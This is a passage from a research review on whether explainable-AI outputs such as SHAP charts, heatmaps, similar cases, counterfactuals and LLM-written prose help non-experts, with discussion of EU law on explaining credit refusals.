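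In the other experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with a score alone or a score and a heatmap. The researchers also repeated the factory task with crowd workers who had no experience inspecting circuit boards, 288 of whom had help from the AI.

The table shows results with the score alone, then with the heatmap added. Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty items people identified and the share of faultless items they passed, so guessing would score 50%.

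| Participants | Balanced accuracy | Followed the AI when it was right | Overruled the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | 88.6% → 96.3% | 93.5% → 98.6% | 86.4% → 96.9% |
| Crowd workers, same task | 81.4% → 87.6% | 92.9% → 95.2% | 65.8% → 79.1% |
| Radiologists | 79.1% → 83.8% | 72.4% → 82.1% | 57.7% → 50.8% |

The factory workers improved on every measure and took no longer. With heatmaps, they found 93% of the defects instead of 82%, and nearly three quarters of them did better than the AI alone. The crowd workers also improved, and their result matters most for the claim about non-experts because they knew neither the field nor machine learning. Another group of crowd workers, who had no AI, reached only 72.4%.

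The crowd workers' result needs some caution because only half of the 861 people who started ended up in the final sample. Most of the others dropped out, failed the tutorial or ran out of time. The gain stayed between about 5 and 7 percentage points when the researchers put back people who had run out of time or had approved every board. Even with heatmaps, however, the crowd workers fell well short of the 95.6% that the AI achieved on its own, so they would have done better to follow its score every time.

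Both groups of radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions, but the group with heatmaps raised fewer false alarms. They agreed with the AI more often when it was right, but also when it was wrong, so they caught slightly fewer of its errors. By the rates in the table, they judged about 39 of the 50 X-rays correctly, compared with about 35 for the other group. Like the loan officer, they were more accurate because they agreed with the AI more often. The AI was wrong on only five X-rays, so the difference in errors caught may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the heatmaps helped radiologists catch the AI's errors.

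Senoner and colleagues also cite a smaller effect from a 2023 study by Jabbour and colleagues on diagnosing hospital patients, where explanations improved accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. They suggest that participants may have lost trust in the AI because some of its advice was deliberately biased.

### Why did the heatmaps help when SHAP did not?

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) gave 159 participants a similar task: checking a model's alerts, as bank staff do when a model flags possible fraud. Most participants were students with a basic knowledge of explainable machine learning, so they had more training than lay users.

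In one part of the study, 102 undergraduates judged whether a model had correctly flagged people as earning more than $50,000 a year. They saw five facts about each person and the model's confidence, first without SHAP scores and later with them. They judged 59% of the cases correctly without the scores and 61% with them. A further statistical test indicated that any true difference was smaller than 5 percentage points. The scores did not make the task feel easier either. However, participants judged the same cases both times, so they may have stuck to their earlier answers.

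The other part avoided that problem by giving each person one set of cases with SHAP scores and a different set without them. The 57 participants, most of them graduate students in computer science or data science, checked a model that predicted school pupils' maths results from 13 features. Again, SHAP made no significant difference, but the result was too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect.

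The SHAP scores drew people's attention to facts they would have overlooked, but noticing those facts did not help them tell correct alerts from false ones. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 people who saw the scores mentioned the number of absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who did not see them. Weerts and colleagues also found that the undergraduates relied heavily on the model's confidence, and some mentally adjusted it when a SHAP score seemed counter-intuitive.

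Factory experience raised scores overall, but the heatmaps improved balanced accuracy by similar amounts for crowd workers (6.3 percentage points) and factory workers (7.7). Knowledge of the field therefore doesn't explain why the heatmaps worked better.

A more likely reason is that people could check the heatmap against the board. If the heatmap marks a spot where a component should be, a worker can compare that spot with the picture of the faultless board and see whether the component is there. The worker doesn't need to know how the AI calculated its score, or even whether the heatmap is faithful to that calculation. A loan officer can't check a SHAP chart in the same way. The officer can confirm that the applicant has large debts, but not that those debts will lead to missed payments, because that hasn't happened yet.

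The other experiments mostly fit this explanation. X-rays fall in between, since a radiologist can examine the marked area but has no picture of the same patient's healthy lungs to compare it with. The red message about bathrooms in the apartment experiment also worked by pointing to something people could check. However, it appeared only when the model was wrong, which nobody can know in advance in real use. The comparison by Pafla, Larson and Hancock fits less well, because people could check the highlighted words against the passage and still did no better, though a small defect on a circuit board is easier to miss than a phrase in a short text.

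Another difference is that the factory system was right far more often than the one that predicted student dropouts, so anything that made people follow it more would have raised their accuracy. Following the AI more could explain the radiologists' gain, but not all of the factory result, because both the factory workers and the crowd workers also overruled more of the AI's errors when they had heatmaps.

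## What does a person refused credit or a contract need to be told?

A loan officer can use an explanation to decide whether to follow the model, but a refused applicant sees one only after the bank has decided. The applicant may want to understand the refusal, correct an error in the bank's data, contest the decision or get a better result next time. A list of importance scores helps much more with some of these aims than with others.

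The feature importance chart is most useful for understanding the decision, because its bars for debt and income account for the gap between the applicant's prediction and the average. But it doesn't show the 50% threshold for approval.

To correct an error, the applicant needs the figures that the bank used. If the bank has recorded debts of €40,000 for someone who owes €4,000, they can spot the mistake from a bar labelled "debt: €40,000" but not from one labelled only "debt". Even with the figures, the scores can draw attention away from an error. If the bank has recorded a high salary as an average one, the bar for income may be close to zero. The applicant then has little reason to check it, although the correct salary would have raised the prediction.

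To contest a decision, a person has to argue that it was wrong or unlawful. A long bar for nationality on a feature importance chart would give them an argument, but a long bar for debt probably wouldn't, because lenders have good reason to consider debt. The chart doesn't explain why this amount of debt is too much, and it can't show information the model didn't use, such as a relative's offer to guarantee the loan.

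The scores are least useful for changing the outcome and can mislead applicants who try, which is the mismatch criticism in practice. An applicant who takes debt's 22.5 points as the gain from paying it off expects to reach only 42.5%, too little for approval. But replacing their debt with other applicants' debts already gives an average prediction of 50%. If less debt always helps, having none would raise the prediction above 50%, and the bank would approve the loan.

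### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered what a refused customer has a right to know in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in the judgment as CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria that she could not afford it.

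CK asked for an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions that significantly affect them. The company gave her a score that showed very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand. It also told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, which is a simple feature importance explanation. In October 2019, an Austrian court found that this explanation did not let her understand how the company had arrived at her score.

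The company argued that trade secrecy protected everything else. The City of Vienna was responsible for enforcing the 2019 decision but declined to do so, although the company had told CK nothing new. She went to court again, and the court appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

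The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the law required all this. On 27 February 2025, the CJEU ruled that CK had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, and that the company had to give one however complicated its model was. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how.

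According to the judgment, the Vienna court could also find it clear enough, in a case like CK's, to tell the customer how far different data would have led to a different result. The loan applicant, for example, might be told that the bank would have approved the loan if their debts had been below €5,000. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on consumer law, presents this as part of what companies must provide, but the judgment describes it only as something a court could accept.

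Under the ruling, CK's right to check that her data are correct is also separate from her right to an explanation, so a company cannot satisfy one by granting the other. If the company used a different assessment from the one it sent her, it must explain the difference. If it believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the information to a court or the data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. According to the commentary, consumers still can't directly demand to know how much weight a credit agency gives to each kind of data.

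### Who chooses the alternative?

According to the CJEU, the main purpose of the explanation is to let people express their view of the decision and contest it. The kind of explanation it suggests seems better suited to helping them change the outcome. An applicant who learns that a debt below €5,000 would have been acceptable knows what to aim for, but has no more reason than before to think the refusal was wrong.

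Telling applicants what change would have reversed a refusal can expose a bad reason, for example if the bank would have approved the same person at an address in another district. But usually any of several changes would have reversed it, and someone has to choose which to report. The bank could mention the applicant's debt and leave out the address, and its explanation would still be true.

Langenbucher and Bauer, two professors at Goethe University Frankfurt, object in *Explaining Credit Scores* that only the scoring company has the model, so only it can work out the alternatives, and it has an interest in choosing those that make its decisions look good. Neither the customer nor an outside observer could easily tell what it had omitted. Langenbucher and Bauer propose that a neutral body, probably a public one, should have access to the model and produce explanations in a standard form.

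Langenbucher and Bauer also think the court was too quick to dismiss the formula. Most customers couldn't use it, but a specialist acting for them could condense it into an explanation they could follow, or audit it for a lawsuit. The procedure for trade secrets only partly answers this objection, because it lets a court or authority examine disputed information only if the customer would otherwise be entitled to receive it.

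### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU AI Act's *Article 86* gives people a newer right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, according to *New application dates high risk AI system rules* from Leaseurope, the leasing industry's association.

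The GDPR rules in CK's case concern decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 has no such condition, so it also covers a loan officer who looks at the model's prediction and then decides. In the loan example, the bank has the duty to explain because it uses the system, even if another company built the model. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so fully automated refusals may fall under the GDPR instead. Article 86 doesn't specify what form an explanation should take. A bank might argue that a ranking of features states the "main elements" of its decision, and a customer might reply that it is neither clear nor meaningful to them.

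It is less certain when the right begins. Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment that came into force a few days earlier, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the postponement does not mention, so on a plain reading the right has applied since August 2026.

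Lawyers' comments on the amendment support that reading in general terms. *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, by the law firm Steptoe, concludes that obligations the amendment does not specifically address keep their starting dates. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the German firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, likewise ties the new dates to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III.

Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. A bank could therefore argue that its model will not legally be high-risk until December 2027. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III.

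The other complication is that the amended Act partly exempts existing systems. If a high-risk system was already in use before the postponed rules begin, the Act applies to those who supply or use it only if its design later changes significantly. Taken literally, this could free a private bank from Article 86 for as long as it keeps the same model. The preamble to the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), suggests a narrower purpose. It describes the exemption as a way to give providers more time and spare existing products additional requirements and certification, and does not mention customers' rights there. Steptoe's general rule about dates does not settle either point.

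### Would a SHAP chart satisfy the law?

*The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) asked legal experts to judge explanations of a loan refusal against the GDPR. The researchers approached about thirty specialists in law and AI. Nine completed a questionnaire and six gave interviews of about half an hour.

The study's fictional bank used a model trained on real German credit records and refused anyone whose predicted risk was too high. Each expert answered as the bank's in-house legal adviser, though the explanations were meant for ordinary customers. Each saw a global SHAP chart and two of three explanations of the individual refusal: a SHAP chart, a table of counterfactual examples, and a pair of rules, one for the refusal and one for the opposite result.

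| Explanation | Experts | Enough to contest the refusal? | Enough to check that it was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global SHAP chart | 9 | no | no |
| SHAP chart for the customer | 8 | evenly split | clearly no |
| Counterfactual examples | 6 | yes, by a small majority | no |
| Rules | 4 | no or undecided | opinions varied |

With so few people, the differences between the rows mean little. The experts agreed more on how hard the explanations were to follow. One said they would need extra training to interpret the global chart, and another called the customer's SHAP chart "too difficult for me". These were lawyers who worked on AI, so an average bank customer probably wouldn't have found the charts easier.

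One expert thought the customer's SHAP chart could still be useful because it would show customers where to ask further questions, and they could contest the decision "even if they do not understand the explanation". CK did challenge Dun & Bradstreet without understanding its assessment, because being refused despite a good score was reason enough to suspect a mistake. But she then spent years in court trying to obtain the explanation. Unlike the expert, the CJEU held that the right to contest a decision cannot fully protect people who don't first understand the reasons for it. State and colleagues conclude that, overall, the explanations did not enable customers to exercise their rights.

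The counterfactual examples drew the same criticism as the CJEU's suggestion. One expert thought they would please customers by showing them how to improve their creditworthiness, but would not help in judging whether the bank had discriminated. In the interviews, two participants wanted the bank to justify its decision under the law as well as explain how the model had reached it. One of them said that explanations like these mostly leave out the arguments a customer would want to make. Another participant thought an efficient complaints procedure mattered more than whether customers could understand the rules.

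The experts' judgments hardly changed whether the model had correctly classed a customer as high risk or refused one by mistake. One said that they needed to know how the model worked, whatever the result. That is a reasonable legal position, since a right to an explanation would be little use if the bank had to admit its mistake first. It also means the study can't show whether any of the explanations would help a wrongly refused customer discover the mistake.

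Most of the experts' suggestions were about presentation. They generally favoured combining text with charts, and some recommended plainer language, or a short explanation with more detail for those who want it. No refused customers took part, so these are lawyers' views of what customers need.

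## Can the same information be redesigned so that non-experts can read it?

Redrawing the same chart seems to achieve little. When Collaris and colleagues altered the waterfall and force plots, people's scores hardly changed. Most designers have gone further and changed the content by adding background information, choosing inputs that people recognise, or showing other cases in place of importance scores. Their experiments measured both how well people performed with the new design and how much they liked it, and the two results often differ.

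### Adding context and letting people explore

In *Conception et évaluation d'interfaces utilisateur explicatives pour systèmes complexes en apprentissage automatique*, a thesis on explanations for non-experts, Bove (2023) treats missing context as a main fault of feature importance scores. A driver may learn that their age raised their car insurance price without knowing why insurers care about age. Bove designed an insurance interface that presented the scores on cards and added information about the model, car insurance and matters outside the model. Some versions also let people explore the scores interactively and look at examples.

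In a laboratory experiment, Bove measured people's satisfaction and tested their comprehension with questions about the scope of the explanation, the effect of each feature and whether the explanation applied only to the case shown. Bove concludes in the thesis that context and exploration both make the scores more intelligible, by which she means both comprehension and satisfaction. A 2022 conference paper on the experiment, by Bove and colleagues, reports the two separately. Among the 80 participants, context clearly raised satisfaction, but its effect on comprehension fell just short of statistical significance. Exploration also raised satisfaction, and combining it with context brought no further improvement.

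Interactive explanations have stronger support. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) asked 199 people to work out how an algorithm made university admissions decisions. Those who could change an applicant's details and watch the decision change understood the algorithm better than those with a static display. Showing the algorithm's inner workings also helped, though less. The interactive version took longer to use, and neither feature affected people's trust in the algorithm.

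Interaction lets users test changes directly, which a fixed chart does not. The refused loan applicant could lower their debt on the screen and see whether the prediction passed 50%, instead of having to infer it from a bar of −22.5. But users have to try the right values. Participants in the crowd-lending experiment by Chromik and colleagues could also invent borrowers, yet they learned little about the model.

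### Choosing features that people understand

Context and interaction don't help much if the reader doesn't know what a feature means. In *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025) compare two reasons for refusing a loan. Most applicants would understand that their income was too low, but few would understand a low score for "character". The researchers developed two questionnaires to measure how understandable a feature is, one for numerical features and one for categorical features.

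The questionnaire for numerical features has eight statements, rated from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Some are about comprehension, such as whether the person understands the units and can tell a high value from a low one. Others are about whether the feature should influence the prediction and whether that would be fair. A feature can therefore score higher because people approve of it. All the answers are also self-reported, including those about comprehension.

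In *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) used the scores to choose a model's features. One of their models used medical measurements to predict whether a person smokes. The researchers ranked 24 features by how much they helped the prediction, kept the top eight, and from those chose the five that people understood best. For comparison, they trained another model on the five most informative features, whether or not people understood them.

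| | Five most informative | Five chosen for understandability too |
|---|---|---|
| Features in both models | height, gender, haemoglobin | height, gender, haemoglobin |
| Features in one model only | Gtp, serum creatinine | age, weight |
| Average understandability (1 to 5) | 3.54 | 3.79 |
| Balanced accuracy | 75.4% | 75.5% |

Gtp is a liver enzyme that doctors measure in the blood. A person might read that the first model predicted they smoke because their Gtp is above average, and that the second predicted it because of their age. Swapping in the more understandable features did not reduce accuracy, but a model with all 24 features reached 83.1%. The researchers tuned that model differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that cutting the list to five features reduced accuracy far more than choosing understandable ones did. Using five features did not reduce accuracy in a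 second pair of models, which predicted whether customers would leave a telecoms company. Both reached about 75%, compared with 73.3% for a model with all 19 features.

The method changes the model itself, so the explanation can stay as faithful as before. A designer who kept Gtp in the model but left it off the chart would be hiding one of the reasons for the prediction.

To test the result, Rossberg and colleagues turned SHAP scores into short explanations in a fixed format. They showed 60 people pairs of explanations for the same case and asked which they understood better. People had an estimated 64.5% chance of choosing the version with more understandable features for the telecoms cases, and about 72% for the medical ones. Another 59 people rated the explanations individually on a scale from 10 to 50. The two versions' ratings differed by 1.03 points for telecoms and 0.08 for medicine,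 and neither difference was statistically significant. People may notice a clearer label only when they see it beside a worse one. The experiment didn't test whether anyone understood the model better.

Features with familiar names can also be hard to understand. People rated "hearing (right)" fairly low for understandability, perhaps because they didn't know its units. Even a feature that everyone understands can be a puzzling reason for a prediction. For example, a reader may wonder what height has to do with smoking.

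### Explaining a puzzling association

In *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) studied this difficulty with models that classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. In one model, the word "problems" counted towards a positive review, which looks like a mistake unless the reader realises that happy customers often write "no more problems" or "without any problems". The word "fit" counted towards a negative review of car products, because customers seldom mention that a part fits and often complain when it doesn't. A feature importance chart would show both scores accurately but not the reason for either.

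The researchers tested three kinds of help: a pie chart of how many positive and negative reviews contained the word, a list of 25 positive and 25 negative reviews that used it, and a set of common phrases around it, such as "5 minutes to install" and "broke within minutes" for "minutes". They found the phrases automatically, by adding neighbouring words until a language model could classify the phrase as positive or negative.

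Each of the 300 participants saw four puzzling words, with either no help or one of five combinations of help. They judged whether each word pointed to a positive or negative review and described when people would use it that way. They also said whether the model should treat the word as strong evidence, and the correct answer was always yes. Without help, participants judged the direction correctly 50% of the time, no better than guessing, and answered both questions correctly 25% of the time. The table shows which kinds of help led to a statistically significant improvement.

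| Help | Direction of the word | Direction and use as evidence | Valid situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pie chart | yes | yes | no |
| Reviews | no | yes | yes |
| Phrases | yes | no | yes |
| Reviews and pie chart | yes | yes | no |
| Phrases and pie chart | yes | yes | yes |

People can almost read the direction off the pie chart, since a mostly positive pie means a positive word. The last column is therefore better evidence that they understood the reason. People who saw only the pie chart gave more correct answers than those without help, but they didn't feel they understood the model better or find the chart more helpful. Adding reviews or phrases to the chart improved those ratings as well. No kind of help made people more confident in their answers or increased their workload.

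Designers wouldn't have to add notes to every feature. Qu and colleagues used a language model to predict which words people would see as positive or negative, and its predictions closely matched participants' judgments (a correlation of 0.91 across 600 words). A designer could compare such predictions with the weights of the model being explained and add notes only where they disagree. The phrases are harder to reproduce outside text. The age of a bank account has no neighbouring words to show why it matters, so a lender would need to get the reason from elsewhere.

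### Showing similar cases

An estate agent can justify a price by pointing to a similar house that sold recently and adjusting for the differences. Zhang and colleagues built explanations on the same principle. Their method starts from a real case with a known result instead of an average. It then changes its features one at a time until they match the case in question, and shows how each change affects the price.

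In one example, the house in question has 910 square feet of living space. A similar house with 1,180 square feet sold for $600,000.

| Change to the similar house | Effect on price | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|
| None | | $600,000 |
| Living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 | $523,200 |
| Condition from 3 to 4 | +$2,800 | $525,900 |
| Distance to downtown from 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$44,800 | $570,700 |

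The figures contain a small rounding difference. Another similar house sold for $710,000, and its adjusted price is $662,300. The display estimates $620,200 by averaging the two adjusted prices, giving slightly more weight to the more similar house.

The method finds the steps by looking for a path between the two houses that follows the model's predictions. It also favours paths with few changes, in which each feature changes only once and no step is much larger than the others. These preferences make the path easier to read but can make it less faithful to the model. In the example, the model's predictions for the two houses are $554,400 and $504,600, a difference of $49,800, but the steps add up to only $29,200. The last step may also puzzle readers, because it adds $44,800 for a location about 80 metres closer to downtown.

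Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 330 people, who estimated house prices or salaries. Everyone saw one to four similar cases. One group saw them without adjustments, and another saw them adjusted in a single step. A third group saw a weight for each feature, the display closest to a feature importance explanation. The group with step-by-step adjustments made the most accurate estimates and gave the narrowest ranges for the true value. People did best with two or three similar cases, and their errors grew with a fourth. Participants didn't find the step-by-step version any easier to use than the others.

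The better estimates may not reflect better understanding, because people could have copied the price the display had already calculated. The researchers' own tests showed that this price was more accurate with step-by-step adjustments. In a preliminary study with 25 students, one participant who saw single-step adjustments only checked that they went in a sensible direction and then followed the displayed price. Another became convinced after a few cases and felt too lazy to open the detailed steps. Nobody had to predict what the model would do with a new house, which would have tested comprehension more directly.

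Examples can also help people notice that a model is wrong. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested this with handwritten digits in Kannada, a south Indian script that their English-speaking participants were unlikely to know. The usual method explains a prediction by showing the most similar images of the predicted digit. If the model mistakes a badly written 6 for a 4, this method picks the 4s that look most like the 6, which makes the mistake seem reasonable.

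Ford and Keane chose typical examples instead. They made a standard image of each digit from the median of its training images, and used LIME and another importance method to find the parts that matter most for recognising it. They then picked the three training images closest to the standard in those parts. Participants saw these images but not the importance scores, so they could see that a badly written 6, for example, looks out of place beside three typical 4s.

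The 98 participants judged 36 predictions, half of them wrong. Those who saw typical examples judged 70% correctly, compared with 65% for those who saw the most similar ones. They were also faster, at 12.9 seconds per image versus 15.7. They did better mainly on the model's mistakes, which they rated as less likely to be correct than the other group did. Both groups rated the correct predictions almost the same. But those who saw typical examples didn't find their examples more helpful or trust the system more than the other group did.

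This method helps people check a prediction rather than understand the reason for it. The formula that ranks the examples uses the digit the model predicted, but not the image being classified. The three 4s therefore show what a 4 normally looks like, not why the model classified the image as a 4. People could compare an item with a good example, as in the Siemens factory, but a loan officer cannot do this.

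### Counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual explanations suit an applicant who wants to change the outcome, but they may be harder to read than importance scores. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compared the two on loan decisions. The 288 participants, most with little experience of such decisions, each approved or rejected eight applications. One group had no AI, and another saw only the AI's prediction, its confidence and its general accuracy. Each of the other four groups also saw one type of explanation: similar applications, a SHAP bar chart, a rule, or three counterfactual versions of the application.

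Participants rated the counterfactuals as harder to understand than the SHAP chart, and the difference was statistically significant. But each participant gave only a single rating, at the end, and Cau and Spano didn't measure comprehension, so the result shows only that counterfactuals lowered perceived understanding.

The participants' decisions hint at the opposite. In the main analysis, neither counterfactuals nor SHAP charts improved accuracy significantly at the researchers' strict threshold of p < 0.01, although counterfactuals came closer (p = 0.015, against 0.035 for SHAP). A follow-up analysis accounting for whether the AI was right found that counterfactuals did improve accuracy significantly, though by less when the AI was right. Participants also found the decisions easier with counterfactuals when the AI was right. The researchers found these effects after their planned tests,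 so another experiment is needed to confirm them.

The format may explain why people found the counterfactuals hard. Each one repeated all eleven attributes of the application and highlighted the changed values, so readers had to compare three full versions with the original. Silva and colleagues wrote their counterfactuals by hand, about everyday preferences, and these got the highest ratings in their experiment. The kind of change may also matter. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people understood counterfactuals that changed a category better than ones that changed a number.

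Non-experts may understand a decision better when they see several counterfactuals instead of one. Bove's 2023 conference paper compared the two in a loan scenario with 112 participants and found that several counterfactuals improved both comprehension and satisfaction. An applicant who sees only that a smaller debt would have helped may conclude that nothing else would, and a second example with a higher income corrects this. Bove also tried tools for comparing the examples, and these looked promising for satisfaction.

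In the 2023 experiment by Xuan and colleagues, counterfactuals misled fewer people than the bar chart did, although people rated the chart as easier. A designer who relied on those ratings would choose the chart, and more users would misunderstand the explanation without noticing.

### Performance and preference

These experiments used different tasks and comparison groups, so their results can't be used to rank the redesigns. The table shows how each redesign changed people's performance and opinions.

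| Redesign | Compared with | Performance | Opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context added to importance scores | The scores alone | Comprehension slightly higher, not significant | More satisfied |
| Interactive display | Static display | Comprehension higher | Trust unchanged |
| More understandable features | Most informative features | Not tested | Preferred side by side, but no difference in separate ratings |
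| Phrases and pie chart for puzzling words | The word alone | Comprehension higher | Felt they understood more |
| Step-by-step adjusted cases | Other displays of similar cases | Estimates more accurate | No easier to use |
| Typical examples | Most similar examples | More predictions judged correctly | No more helpful or trusted |
| Counterfactuals | SHAP chart | No clear difference in decisions | Harder to understand |
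| Several counterfactuals | One counterfactual | Comprehension higher | More satisfied |

Measured comprehension clearly rose in three of these cases: the interactive display, the help with puzzling words and the several counterfactuals. Each gave people information they would otherwise have lacked. This favours the mismatch criticism over the complexity criticism, since people did better with more material when it answered their question. It doesn't show that more material always helps, given the fourth similar house and the eight visible weights in the apartment experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues.

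Opinions are a poor substitute for such tests. If Ford and Keane had asked only about helpfulness and trust, they would have seen no benefit in typical examples. The preference for more understandable features may or may not reflect better comprehension.

### Readers who cannot see the chart

Most of these designs are still made for readers who can see. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 studies that tested explanations on users. SHAP appeared in 33 of them and LIME in 30, usually as charts. Three studies considered accessibility, mainly by choosing colours that colour-blind people can tell apart. Only one included participants who reported impaired vision.

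The researchers then built a website that predicts traffic flow and works with a screen reader, which reads the page aloud. It offers a simple and a detailed version of both LIME and SHAP. After advice from accessibility experts, some of whom had sight loss, the team added a written description to every chart. They also let users move through the detailed SHAP plot with the keyboard and hear a sound for each data point.

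Three people with sight loss, two of them blind and one who used a magnifier, tried the website in an online session. All three said the simple versions gave them a better overall understanding, although people preferred detailed LIME explanations when they wanted depth. One had difficulty with the detailed SHAP plot even with its description. Tables were hard to follow because listeners struggled to picture the rows and columns, even when the screen reader announced the headings. The participants preferred a paragraph or a few short points.

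Peixoto and colleagues present this as a preliminary result, and three people's opinions can't establish which format works best. But the session shows that adding a description to a chart may not be enough. The text beside the simple LIME chart, for example, explained that a higher bar meant more influence but didn't give the value of any bar. In the refused applicant's case, one spoken sentence could give a listener the same information as the bars: "Your debt lowered the prediction by 22.5 percentage points, and your income lowered it by 17.5."

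## Does turning the numbers into text solve the problem?

A language model can turn each applicant's scores into sentences within seconds, so a refused applicant doesn't have to interpret a chart. That should help if the charts themselves are the obstacle, as the complexity criticism holds. But text written from the scores contains no more information about the bank's model than the scores do. If the text adds anything, such as a reason why debt matters, it must have come from somewhere else, and the applicant can't tell whether the bank supplied it or the language model made it up.

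### From scores to prose

Software first computes the importance scores for a prediction. A program then puts the scores into a prompt along with context, such as what the model is for and what each feature means. Finally, a language model turns this into prose.

Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025), in *ContextualSHAP*, describe a software package that turns SHAP results into text. When they gave SHAP results to ChatGPT without context, the summaries were often inaccurate or misleading. The raw data may, for instance, record sex as 0 or 1 or give a height without a unit. Their package therefore sends ChatGPT the chart, a table of scores, a description of each feature and the purpose of the model. If the reader is not a specialist, it also asks for everyday language. Each explanation takes about 15 seconds and costs 1.7 US cents.

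ChatGPT also mixed up two symbols on the waterfall plot: E[f(X)], the average prediction, and f(x), the prediction for the individual case. In the loan example, this would mean confusing 60% with 20%. The package now defines both symbols in every prompt. It also adds a reminder that a prediction is a statistical estimate, so that people don't mistake a predicted risk of disease for a diagnosis.

Truss and colleagues point out that the scores may misrepresent the model, and the text may misrepresent the scores. Careful writing can prevent only the second kind of error.

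### One refusal in three forms

*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) distinguishes between descriptions and narratives. A description puts the list of scores into sentences, while a narrative connects the features to explain why the model made its prediction.

| Form | Explanation |
|---|---|
| Scores | Average prediction 60%, debt −22.5, income −17.5, prediction 20% |
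| Description | The model predicts a 20% chance of approval, compared with an average of 60%. Debt lowered the prediction by 22.5 percentage points and income lowered it by 17.5. |
| Narrative | The model **started with your income**, which is low, and this **cut your chance of approval to 42.5%**. You would **therefore struggle to keep up the repayments**. Your large debts, **a sign that you spend more than you earn**, then brought the chance down to 20%. **If you cleared them, it would return to 42.5%.** |

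The narrative is easy to follow, but the scores support none of the claims in bold.

| Claim | Problem |
|---|---|
| The model started with income | SHAP averages over both orders of adding the features, and neither is the order in which the model works. |
| Income cut the chance to 42.5% | The prediction with only income known is 50%. |
| The applicant would struggle with repayments | This is a causal claim about the applicant's life, but the scores describe only the model's prediction. |
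| The applicant spends more than they earn | The model had no data on spending. |
| Clearing the debts would raise the chance to 42.5% | Replacing them with other applicants' debts already gives an average of 50%, and having no debt would probably lead to approval. |

The last mistake could do the most harm, because it would discourage the applicant from paying off the debts and applying again. The words "low" and "large" don't come from the scores either, but the bank can check them against its other applicants.

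The description avoids all five mistakes, but readers can misinterpret its numbers just as they can on the chart.

### Reasons the scores do not contain

Language models make such mistakes in practice. Cedro and Martens give an example from German credit data, in which a 22-year-old woman who rents her home wanted to borrow €3,632. The credit model classed her as a good risk. According to the SHAP scores, the size of the loan counted against her (0.13 towards bad risk) and her age counted in her favour (0.12 towards good risk). Renting, the length of the loan and her sex each helped her slightly.

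Several systems using the language model GPT-4.1 then explained the prediction from these scores. In one explanation, her young age "contributed to a higher risk classification", when the scores showed the opposite. Another was right about the effect of her age but wrong about the effect of renting, and it ended by explaining why the model had leaned towards bad risk, although the model had classed her as a good risk. In a third, the size of the loan "may signal confidence in repayment ability". The scores give no basis for this claim, which presents the main factor against her as a possible point in her favour.

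The signs probably caused some of the confusion. A positive score meant a higher chance of bad risk, so it counted against the prediction, which was good risk. A system that filled in fixed sentences, without a language model, made the same mistake and reported that loan size had a positive influence on the prediction of good risk. One case can't show how often such mistakes happen, but each of these texts would look reasonable to the applicant.

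Cedro and Martens were comparing the style of the texts, and the seven metrics they propose also measure style. One of them tests whether the order of the sentences matters. It uses perplexity, a measure of how hard a language model finds it to predict a text's words:

continuity = (perplexity of the shuffled sentences − perplexity of the original) / perplexity of the original

Shuffling should make a story much harder to predict but have less effect on a list. It raised the perplexity of a narrative about the German applicant from 15.10 to 22.89, a score of 0.52, and that of a plain description from 4.65 to 6.49, a score of 0.40.

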